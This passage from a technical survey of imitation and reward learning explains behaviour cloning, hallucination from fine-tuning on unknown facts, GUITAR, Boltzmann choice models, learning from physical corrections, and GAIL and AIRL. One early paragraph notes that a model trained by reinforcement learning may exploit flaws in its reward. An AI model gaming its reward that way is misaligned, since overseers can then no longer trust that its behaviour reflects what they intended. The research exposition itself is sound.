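Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as confidently as someone who had observed it. If a model assigns equal probability to ten counties, it names the right one 10 per cent of the time and states every answer with the same confidence. It almost never answers "I don't know" because the writer almost never wrote that.

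The same problem affects how often a model asks for help. Cloning teaches it to ask questions as often as the writer did, which is too rarely if the writer knew more than the model. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the writer will also use a calculator too rarely, even if both have the same facts. If the model knows more than the writer, it may gather information it does not need and then decide as badly as the writer would. Gao considers this less dangerous than false confidence, because a falsely confident model gives developers no sign that they forgot to supply a relevant fact.

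John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a similar concern in 2023. Training a model to state facts it does not know may teach it to hallucinate, meaning that it makes statements with no basis in its knowledge.

Gao suggests that reinforcement learning can help because it penalises false confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and admitting ignorance earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns $-0.8$ on average. But the model may exploit flaws in the reward, and the usual penalty for moving away from the cloned model discourages improvements in calibration as much as any other change.

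### Testing the effect of unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested part of this argument. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked the language model PaLM 2-S each factual question 170 times, using different example prompts and degrees of randomness. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

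The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Developers who stopped training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, would have seen almost no harm from them. By 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation:

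$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where accuracy is a percentage, and $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning all of them costs about 4 percentage points. The damage also reached kinds of questions that were absent from the training set, though it was smaller there.

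When the training set contained only facts the model did not know, accuracy on the test facts that the original model had known best fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stop to 55.8 per cent at the end of training. Training on facts that the model had sometimes answered correctly gave better results than training only on the best-known facts, because it also improved the model's answers on other facts that it had sometimes answered correctly.

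Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The following table converts their results into outcomes per 100 test questions, for a training set in which half the facts were unknown.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Training length | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
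| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. To write these labels, developers have to first find out what the model knows, so the training answers are no longer simply what an informed person would say.

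The experiment only partly supports the concern. It measured hallucination as a drop in accuracy on short factual questions, so a model that had forgotten facts could have scored the same as one that had learned to guess. It also used a single language model and did not test longer answers.

Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provide more direct evidence of a learned habit. As Gekhman and colleagues summarise the result, a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in its training examples. This fits Gao's argument and explains why the "I don't know" labels work.

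A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sun et al., 2025), suggests an additional cause. It found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that one town is in Hubbard County might then name Hubbard County when asked about something else. The model would be overusing a particular answer rather than guessing out of a general habit. "I don't know" labels would avoid this error by keeping the new answers out of the training set.

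### Different bodies and abilities

An agent may have all the relevant information and still be unable to do what the demonstrator does. Suppose a person crosses a stream on a narrow beam in ten steps and never falls, although there is a footbridge further along. A robot with worse balance has a 5 per cent chance of falling at each step, so it would get across on the beam only about 60 per cent of the time, but it would get across every time on the footbridge.

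Behaviour cloning still favours the beam. The demonstrator turned towards the beam at the fork in the path, so a robot that turns towards the footbridge receives a penalty. The recordings contain no states on the way to the footbridge where the robot could offset that penalty. Copying the demonstrator as closely as possible therefore gives this robot a worse policy than crossing by the footbridge, which she never did.

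Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study imitation when no policy available to the learner matches the expert's in every situation. This can happen because human and robot bodies differ, or because a self-driving car may not recognise a hand gesture that a human driver understands. Even two robots of the same model can differ because of wear and manufacturing faults. Neither more data nor better optimisation removes the resulting error, but a learner can find out by trial which deviations from the expert harm its performance.

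Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a policy that does well under whichever candidate reward most favours the expert over the learner:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r}\;\big[J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over $\Pi$, the set of policies the learner can carry out, $r$ ranges over the candidate rewards, and $J_r$ is the expected total of $r$. If every candidate reward is higher for reaching the other side, taking the footbridge can score well even though the robot's actions differ from the person's.

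Searching for such a policy from the start of the task can take very many trials. Earlier methods shortened the search by starting practice runs in states from the expert's demonstrations. When the learner is less able than the expert, some of this practice is wasted. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' method, GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), therefore also starts practice runs in states that the learner can reach, such as those in recordings of a similar robot. These recordings need not show expert performance, but they should cover the states that the learner's best available policy would visit. In the example, the robot would practise on the way to the footbridge as well as on the beam.

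Jia and others proved in 2024 that no method can guarantee an efficient search without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert. The guarantee for GUITAR depends on how far the learner's best available improvements fall short of the best possible ones, averaged over the states in which practice begins. If $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is the largest such shortfall for any policy and candidate reward, it adds at most $T\varepsilon_\Pi$ to the loss over $T$ steps. This term grows linearly with the horizon, unlike the quadratic bound for cloning. But if each step earns between 0 and 1, a run cannot lose more than $T$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is below 1. The analysis also does not account for mistakes that no policy can repair, such as falling off a cliff.

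In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the task. In other tests, the learner's limbs differed from the expert's in length and range of movement. The learner could not practice from the expert's states because its body could not take up the expert's positions. GUITAR learned faster in these tests than inverse reinforcement learning that always began at the start of the task.

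These results probably overstate the practical benefit. In the main experiments, the extra starting states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which engineers would not normally have before training.

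## What demonstrations and corrections say about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what she wants. Researchers usually assume that she chose the behaviour from a set of alternatives and was more likely to choose the better ones. The learner can then infer her preferences from her choice. The inference depends on the alternatives as well as the choice, so a demonstration and a correction can support different conclusions even if they lead to the same movement.

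### Behaviour as an imperfect choice

The usual formula for such a choice is the Boltzmann model. If $C$ is the choice set, meaning the alternatives that the person is assumed to have had, the probability that she picks behaviour $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{b\,r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} e^{b\,r(\xi')}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward that the learner is trying to find, and $b$ measures how reliably the person picks good options. Given two options with rewards 1 and 0, she picks the better one 50 per cent of the time if $b = 0$, 73 per cent if $b = 1$ and 95 per cent if $b = 3$. If $b$ is negative, she tends to pick the worse one.

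Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. If we know only how far a person's average choice falls short of the best one, many probability distributions fit. The Boltzmann model is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about her choices. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $b$. Because it assumes so little, the model is a reasonable default when we know little about a person's mistakes. It poorly describes someone who always errs in the same direction, such as a driver who always brakes too late, and the learner may then mistake her habit for a preference.

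The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the person's choice under that reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. As $b$ grows without limit, this calculation turns into the inequalities in the formal definitions above, which rule out any reward under which another option would have been better.

### What the person could have done instead

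Jeon and colleagues call their framework reward-rational choice. To use it, a designer has to specify the person's options and a grounding, which is a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because the reward depends on what the robot does, while a person's feedback may be a push or the press of a button. For example, a person who can switch a robot off has two options. Leaving it on translates to the robot carrying out the rest of its plan, and switching it off translates to the robot staying where it is. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they preferred it to stay still than to continue with its plan.

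| Feedback | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two runs | The run itself |
| Demonstration | Every run she could have demonstrated | The run itself |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given at that moment | The robot's planned path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Improved path | The robot's path and her replacement | The path itself |
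| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Staying still from then on, or the rest of the plan |

In an example from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), a robot carries a person's mug from a cabinet to a table, but holds it so high that it would break if it fell. If the mug instead travels low to the table, the person could have demonstrated this movement from the start or pushed the robot's arm down while it was moving.

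The robot is considering two rewards that it thinks equally likely. Both give 1 point for carrying the mug low, and one of them also gives 2 points for reaching the table. For a demonstration, the alternatives might be a high path to the table and ten high paths that end somewhere else. With $b = 1$, the probability of the low path to the table is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2 + 10} \approx 0.54 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{e^1}{e^1 + 1 + 10} \approx 0.20,$$

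depending on whether the table matters to her. The probability that it does therefore rises from 50 to 73 per cent. For a correction, the robot was going to the table anyway, so the only alternative is the high path to the table. The low path then has a probability of 0.73 under both rewards, and the robot learns nothing about whether the table matters.

Jeon and colleagues give a similar example using a grid with a rug and a goal. A demonstration that goes around the rug rules out rewards under which the rug is good or the goal is bad. A correction that produces such a path does not show whether the goal is good or bad, because every possible correction ends at the goal.

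People usually do not state their alternatives, so the designer has to guess them and can guess wrong. If the robot with the mug mistook the push for a demonstration, it would become more confident about the table without any evidence. Including alternatives the person could not take can also mislead the learner. Suppose someone crosses a stream on a beam because the footbridge is closed that day. A learner that includes the footbridge among her options will conclude that she dislikes footbridges.

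A correction can be interpreted as a choice from either of two sets, as the table shows. If a passenger moves a car from 1.2 metres to 0.4 metres off the middle of the lane, a learner that compares only the two paths concludes that 0.4 is better than 1.2. A learner that considers every possible push also concludes that she probably preferred 0.4 to 0, although she may have stopped pushing because the car was safe. Bajcsy and colleagues allow for this by including the person's effort in the reward, so that a small push can be the best choice even if a larger one would have produced a better path.

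### Learning from a push

Robots traditionally treat a person's push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues instead have the robot use the push as evidence about the reward and change its behaviour during the same task.

They describe a path by a list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as its length and its closeness to the table. The reward is the weighted sum $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, and the robot has to learn the weights $w$. The method repeats four steps:

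1. The robot plans the path $\xi_R$ that is best under its current weights and follows it with a controller that yields to pushes.
2. When the person pushes, the robot spreads the displacement smoothly along the planned path. It takes the result, $\xi_H$, as the path she wants.
3. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two paths' features: $w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$.
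4. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

The update comes from the Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) \propto e^{\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2}.$$

$\lambda$ sets how much the person dislikes pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the normalising sum by expanding it around the robot's current path. The log probability then becomes $w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R))$ minus an effort term that does not depend on $w$. They also assume that the true weights are probably near the robot's initial weights, $w_0$, which subtracts $\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2 / 2\alpha$. After one push, the weights that maximise the total are $w_0 + \alpha(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R))$, so a larger $\alpha$ lets the same push move the weights further from $w_0$.

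Suppose the robot's path scores 1.0 for length and 0.2 for closeness to the table, while the corrected path scores 1.1 and 0.8. With a step of $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights change by

$$0.5 \times \big[(1.1,\,0.8) - (1.0,\,0.2)\big] = (0.05,\; 0.30).$$

The robot learns to stay closer to the table, as the person wanted. It also learns to penalize long paths less, because moving the arm down happened to lengthen the route. For example, its weight on length might change from $-1$ to $-0.95$, making it slightly more likely to take detours in other tasks too.

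In a user study, participants pushed a robot arm to correct it during three tasks: keeping a cup upright, moving closer to a table and avoiding a laptop. The robot began with the wrong weights. In one condition it learned from the pushes, and in the other it gave way and then returned to its original path. Learning significantly reduced the participants' total effort and the time they spent pushing in all three tasks.

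The researchers could not observe each person's own preferences, so they chose the objectives themselves and showed participants the desired movements. They also gave the robot the relevant features in advance. The study therefore supports the update for adjusting known features, but it does not test whether the robot can discover an unexpected preference.

### Separating intended from accidental changes

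The accidental lesson about length comes partly from the approximation. In the exact Boltzmann model, the weights should move towards the chosen path's features and away from the average features of all the alternatives:

$$\nabla_w \log P(\xi_H \mid w) = b\,\Big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[\Phi(\xi)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose an upward push would have scored 1.1 for length and 0.0 for closeness, and the person could also have left the arm alone. With effort ignored, both weights starting at zero and $b = 1$, the average length of the three options is about 1.07. The same step of 0.5 then changes the weight on length by only 0.017, a third of the earlier amount, because almost any push would have lengthened the path. The weight on closeness rises by 0.23. A robot that compares the correction only with its own path cannot distinguish effects specific to that correction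 from those that almost any push would have had.

Even with a complete choice set, people make accidental changes. CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) introduces *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, a paper by Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues. It starts from the observation that real users' corrections do not isolate exactly what was wrong. Their method identifies the one feature that the person most likely meant to change and updates only its weight. In the example above, closeness changed by 0.6 and length by 0.1, so a robot that picked the larger change would move its weights by $(0, 0.30)$.

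In a user study, participants taught the robot better when it updated one feature at a time than when it updated all features at once, especially when the task required changing several features. However, if someone deliberately changes two features with one push, the robot learns only one of them and the person has to push again. The robot also has to measure the features on comparable scales. If it recorded length in centimetres and closeness in metres, it could mistake a trivial change in length for the main purpose of the push.

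A correction may also concern something that the robot has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes a test based on effort. If an easier push would have produced the same change in the known features, the person probably meant something else. Suppose a robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for laptops. Someone pushes its arm hard to the side to keep a cup of coffee away from her laptop, and the arm also drops a little. A gentle downward push would have lowered it just as much, so the robot should not conclude that she wants it lower.

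### Teaching is different from doing

The usual Boltzmann model assumes that a person's only aim is to do the task well. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may also try to make her preferences clear. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person "literal" if she only performs the task and "pedagogic" if she chooses behaviour that would inform a learner who assumes she is literal. It calls a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is learning from.

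Literal and pedagogic humans can give different demonstrations to, for example, a robot that knows it may use the pavement but does not know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially gives each possibility a probability of one half and then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot concludes that the grass is allowed with probability

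$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13,$$

while a pedagogic robot concludes that it is certainly forbidden. If the human was only walking to work, the pedagogic robot's certainty may be wrong. If the human was teaching, the literal robot is less confident than it could be, but it leans the right way.

We can score each pairing by the average squared difference between 1 and the probability that the robot gives to the truth. Lower numbers are better:

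| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.25 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff, although some of the values may be equal. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff for human $H$ and robot $R$, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

$$U(H_1,R_1) \geq U(H_1,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_1).$$

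The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. A robot that mistakes an ordinary performer for a teacher therefore never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary performer.

This does not prove that a literal robot is always better. In the grass example, a pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60 per cent of people are pedagogic. The proof also assumes that the robot's model of its human is accurate enough to give the best response, and that people's attempts at teaching help a literal robot. The second assumption could fail if a driving instructor exaggerates a turn, because a literal robot might learn to turn too sharply.

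Milli and Dragan tested their conclusion with data from *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues. Sixty people moved through grids that contained a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants received two cents per point. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as well as their own.

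People who were teaching were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly. The loops help show that a colour is safe but don't bring the person closer to the goal. A cloned policy would copy the loops, and a literal reward learner might infer that the person enjoyed walking on those tiles.

In this experiment, however, the literal robot inferred the reward more accurately from people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did from people who were not. When both robots learned from people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the pedagogic model predicted, so the problem was that real people did not behave that way.

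One reason is that some people in the teaching group did not teach as expected. The pedagogic model described only 70.0 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

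A mixture model predicted people's behaviour better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better for predicting behaviour and worse for inferring the reward behind it. One of two models gives nine observed behaviours four times the probability that the other does. But when the causes of those behaviours are inferred with Bayes' rule, the better predictor gives the correct causes a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. Developers who test human models only on how well they predict demonstrations can therefore choose one that is worse for inferring the reward.

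These results favour literal interpretation as a default when nobody knows how people will teach. But the evidence comes from one experiment with simple grids, and another model of teaching might do better. Bajcsy and colleagues also interpret pushes literally in their update, because their model assumes the person pushes as though the robot will act perfectly afterwards. If the person exaggerates a push to make a point, the update will move the weights too far.

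### The same expert behaviour with different alternatives

The 2025 experiment by Metz and colleagues used the same expert segment as both a demonstration and the improved half of a correction. It shows how much the alternatives can matter when the preferred behaviour stays the same.

The two types of feedback differed in what the reward model compared this segment with. For a correction, training raised the probability that the expert segment was better than the learner's original segment. For a demonstration, it raised the probability that the expert segment was better than random behaviour. Metz and colleagues chose random behaviour because it had worked better than comparing demonstrations with other imperfect runs. Both cases used the Boltzmann formula for two options:

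$$P(\text{expert preferred}) = \frac{e^{b\,\hat r(\xi_{\text{expert}})}}{e^{b\,\hat r(\xi_{\text{expert}})} + e^{b\,\hat r(\xi_{\text{other}})}}.$$

A reward model can separate an expert from random movements by learning a crude distinction, such as whether a simulated robot is moving forward. To separate an expert from a fairly good learner, it may have to learn smaller differences in speed or balance. The demonstrations in this experiment were therefore far from the full choice set in the theory, where the person prefers her run to every other run.

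The tests covered ten simulated environments: six walking, running and swimming tasks, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The data for ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections came from 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. The other two types of feedback were descriptions, which scored a group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each type, then used each model to train a new agent by reinforcement learning.

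All six types of feedback could produce capable agents. Some of these agents matched the experts in three environments, but in others, including Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than with the true reward. The two descriptive types generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Comparisons, the most common type in practice, had no general advantage, but their results worsened relatively little with less feedback.

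In the six movement tasks, the rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other types of feedback. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the source of the feedback, since ratings came directly from the true reward and expert behaviour did not. On Humanoid, however, agents came close to the experts even though the learned rewards, particularly those from demonstrations, resembled the true one only weakly. On Ant, agents fell short despite a high correlation. A learned reward therefore has to be tested by training an agent with it, not only by comparing it with the true reward.

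### How noise affected the results

When Metz and colleagues repeated the training with errors in the feedback, the learned rewards were generally less accurate. Accuracy fell more for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons than for those learned from descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations were less accurate to begin with and changed less. The effect on the trained agents varied between environments, but descriptions were usually the most robust.

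Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained on corrections. The researchers simulated errors in corrections by adding noise to the two segments' total rewards and reversing the preference if this changed which total was higher. This mostly affects pairs that are almost equally good, and the researchers suggest that the noise discouraged the reward model from relying on them. A reward model that is less certain about such pairs may be easier to learn from.

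The results do not show which type of feedback is most robust with real people, because the noise differed between types. For demonstrations, the researchers slightly changed the recorded states and actions instead of recording a less skilled expert. The altered recordings might show movements that no robot could make, and they leave out the way one mistake leads to another. The researchers did not model people who misunderstand the task or press the wrong button. The agents' scores suggest that all six types can work, but ranking them would require measuring how people actually err with each.

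### Combining several kinds of feedback

A robot may receive demonstrations before it starts work, corrections while it is working, and comparisons afterwards. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, it can combine them by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, C_i, b_i).$$

Each choice $c_i$ has its own choice set $C_i$ and its own reliability $b_i$. The product is valid only if the choices are independent given the reward. If a developer entered the same expert segment as both a demonstration and a correction, the robot would count the same behaviour twice and become too confident. Demonstrations that people give after watching the robot fail can also violate independence, because the failure influences what they choose to show.

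The same formula can help a robot decide what to ask for. Jeon and colleagues tested this on eight grid worlds, four for learning and four for evaluation. At each of ten steps, the robot chose the question it expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. Demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate. This supports the common practice of starting with demonstrations and continuing with comparisons, although the experiment used simulated humans who never made mistakes.

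The type of feedback a person chooses is also informative. If she switches a robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably thinks that stopping it is better than any correction she could have made. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a "meta-choice" and treat the available types as another choice set.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, applied joint learning to robot arms. According to them, earlier methods that combined several sources needed either prior information about the tasks people had in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Their robot learns the reward as a single neural network, without a list of features, from whatever mixture of demonstrations, corrections and preferences the person gives. After each round, it updates the reward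 and computes a new trajectory in real time. For example, a robot that has never assembled a chair can learn to carry the legs upright.

Without a list of features, designers cannot leave out the one that a correction concerns. But it is also harder to tell which aspect of a movement the person wanted to change, because the network has no separate weight for length or closeness.

*MAVRL* (2026) criticises Mehta and Losey's method for adding up a separate loss for each type of feedback, so that each type's influence depends on design choices such as how often training samples it. MAVRL instead gives each type its own probability model and infers one reward from all of them. The paper reports better results from combining demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops than from any single type, and leaves corrections for others to add. Metz and colleagues built a simpler ensemble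 that averaged six separately trained reward models. It matched the best single type on HalfCheetah but did no better than the average single type on Walker2d. In a preliminary test on HalfCheetah, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone.

A joint probability model still has to specify how reliable each type of feedback is. Suppose a robot is deciding between two rewards, starting from even odds. A certain path scores 1 point more than its only alternative under the first reward and 1 point less under the second. Each time a person chooses that path, the odds in favour of the first reward are multiplied by $e^b$, where $b$ represents the reliability of the feedback. The robot receives three demonstrations that favour the first reward and one comparison that favours the second. If it uses $b = 2$ for everything, the odds become $e^{3 \times 2 - 2} =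 e^4$, so it is 98 per cent sure of the first reward. But if the person finds the controls difficult and $b$ should be only 0.5 for her demonstrations, the odds are $e^{3 \times 0.5 - 2} = e^{-0.5}$, and the probability falls to 38 per cent.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* that $b$ has to be set separately for each type of feedback. Behaviour alone cannot determine its absolute size, because doubling $b$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers can instead give people a task with a known reward, collect each type of feedback, and fit $b$ to how often those people choose well. The fitted values may not carry over to a harder task, since a person who easily guides a robot arm past a laptop may be clumsy when using the arm to pour coffee.

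## Estimating a reward from behaviour the agent did not produce

The Boltzmann model divides by a sum over everything the person could have done. For a demonstration, that sum covers every possible run of the task, so a learner usually has to estimate it from samples. The demonstrations cannot supply these samples by themselves, because they contain only the behaviour the person chose.

### Two averages

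Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the model to whole trajectories. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $r_w(\tau) = w\cdot\Phi(\tau)$, and no chance in the environment,

$$p_w(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot\Phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot\Phi(\tau')}.$$

The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. As with a push on a robot's arm, the gradient is the features of the chosen behaviour minus the average features of the alternatives:

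$$\nabla_w = \underbrace{\overline{\Phi}_E}_{\text{demonstrations}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_w}[\Phi(\tau)]}_{\text{policy under the current reward}}.$$

Suppose the only feature is the car's distance from the middle of the lane. The demonstrator averages 0.1 metres, and a policy trained on the current reward averages 0.6. The gradient is $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$, so the learner penalises distance more heavily. It stops adjusting the reward when the policy also averages 0.1.

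The recordings determine the first number, which stays fixed. The second depends on a policy that the engineers can obtain only by solving a reinforcement learning problem, and it changes whenever the weights change. Early methods calculated $Z$ exactly, which is practical only in small problems with a known model of the environment.

### Reusing samples with importance weights

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the second average from trajectories that other policies had produced. If $q(\tau)$ is the probability with which trajectory $\tau$ entered the collection, each sample receives an importance weight that corrects for its origin:

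$$\mathbb{E}_{p_w}[\Phi] \approx \frac{\sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi(\tau_j)}{\sum_j \omega_j}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{e^{r_w(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

A trajectory counts for more if the current reward favours it and the earlier policies rarely produced it.

The correction is right on average but can be useless in practice, because the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps. Suppose a new policy gives every action in a recorded 100-step drive 1.1 times the probability that the old policy gave it. The drive's weight is then $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If the other 999 recorded drives each have a weight of 1, this drive makes up 93 per cent of the total weight.

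Such an extreme drive is unlikely when the two policies are similar, but the variance still grows exponentially with the horizon. If the old policy steers left or right with equal probability at each step and the new one steers left 60 per cent of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their squares average 1.04. By the usual measure, 1,000 drives of $T$ steps from the old policy are worth $1000/1.04^{T}$ drives from the new one. That is about 20 for 100 steps and less than one for 200.

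Finn and colleagues kept the weights manageable by moving the sampling policy along with the reward:

1. The robot runs its current controller a few times, and the new trajectories join all the earlier ones.
2. The learner updates the reward, using the average probability under all the controllers so far as $q$.
3. It improves the controller slightly for the new reward, with a limit on how far the controller may change, and returns to the first step.

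When the learner used small batches, it had to include the human demonstrations among the samples it used to estimate $Z$. Otherwise it could keep raising the demonstrations' reward without raising the estimate, and the objective often became unbounded. But computing an importance weight for a demonstration requires $q(\tau)$, and nobody knows how likely a person was to produce a given trajectory. Finn and colleagues therefore fitted a single Gaussian to the demonstrated trajectories and used its density as $q(\tau)$.

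A real robot learned two tasks from 25 to 30 human demonstrations each. It placed a dish in a rack in every trial and poured almonds into a cup in 84.7 per cent. An earlier method that sampled from a fixed distribution achieved 0 and 10 per cent respectively. In simulation, giving such methods more samples generally did not help, because all the samples came from the same distribution.

### Training a classifier instead

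Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided products over whole trajectories by comparing individual state-action pairs. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted reward, followed by reinforcement learning, produces a policy that visits each pair exactly as often as the expert does. A learner can therefore try to match these frequencies directly.

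Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell the learner's pairs from the expert's. If $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the frequencies for the learner and the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)}.$$

GAIL then trains the policy to minimise the total of $\log D(s,a)$ over its steps. If the learner visits a state-action pair three times as often as the expert, $D$ is 0.75 and $\log D$ is $-0.29$. If the expert visits it three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.25 and $\log D$ is $-1.39$, and this lower value encourages the learner to visit the pair more often. After each small policy update, GAIL collects new trajectories and updates the discriminator.

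On simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and it matched the expert on Humanoid, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. But each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers thin out demonstrations in this way to make the task harder, and that cloning trained on complete trajectories is competitive with GAIL.

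GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On most of these tasks, 200 expert steps were enough, but the learner could take up to 25 million steps of its own. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that GAIL needed about as much experience as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

GAIL also leaves no reward that another agent could use. Once the learner matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward remains. Their method, AIRL, uses

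$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $D$ is now the probability that the step came from the expert, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. The terms with $h$ cancel between successive steps, so they do not affect which policy is best. They can absorb the part of $f$ that only reflects where a state leads, which leaves $g$ as the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and the designer restricts $g$ in the same way, AIRL can recover it up to a constant, as *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Fu and colleagues used such rewards to train policies in environments that differed considerably from the original one. AIRL still compares the expert with the current policy, so it needs fresh trajectories too.

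### Doing without fresh trajectories

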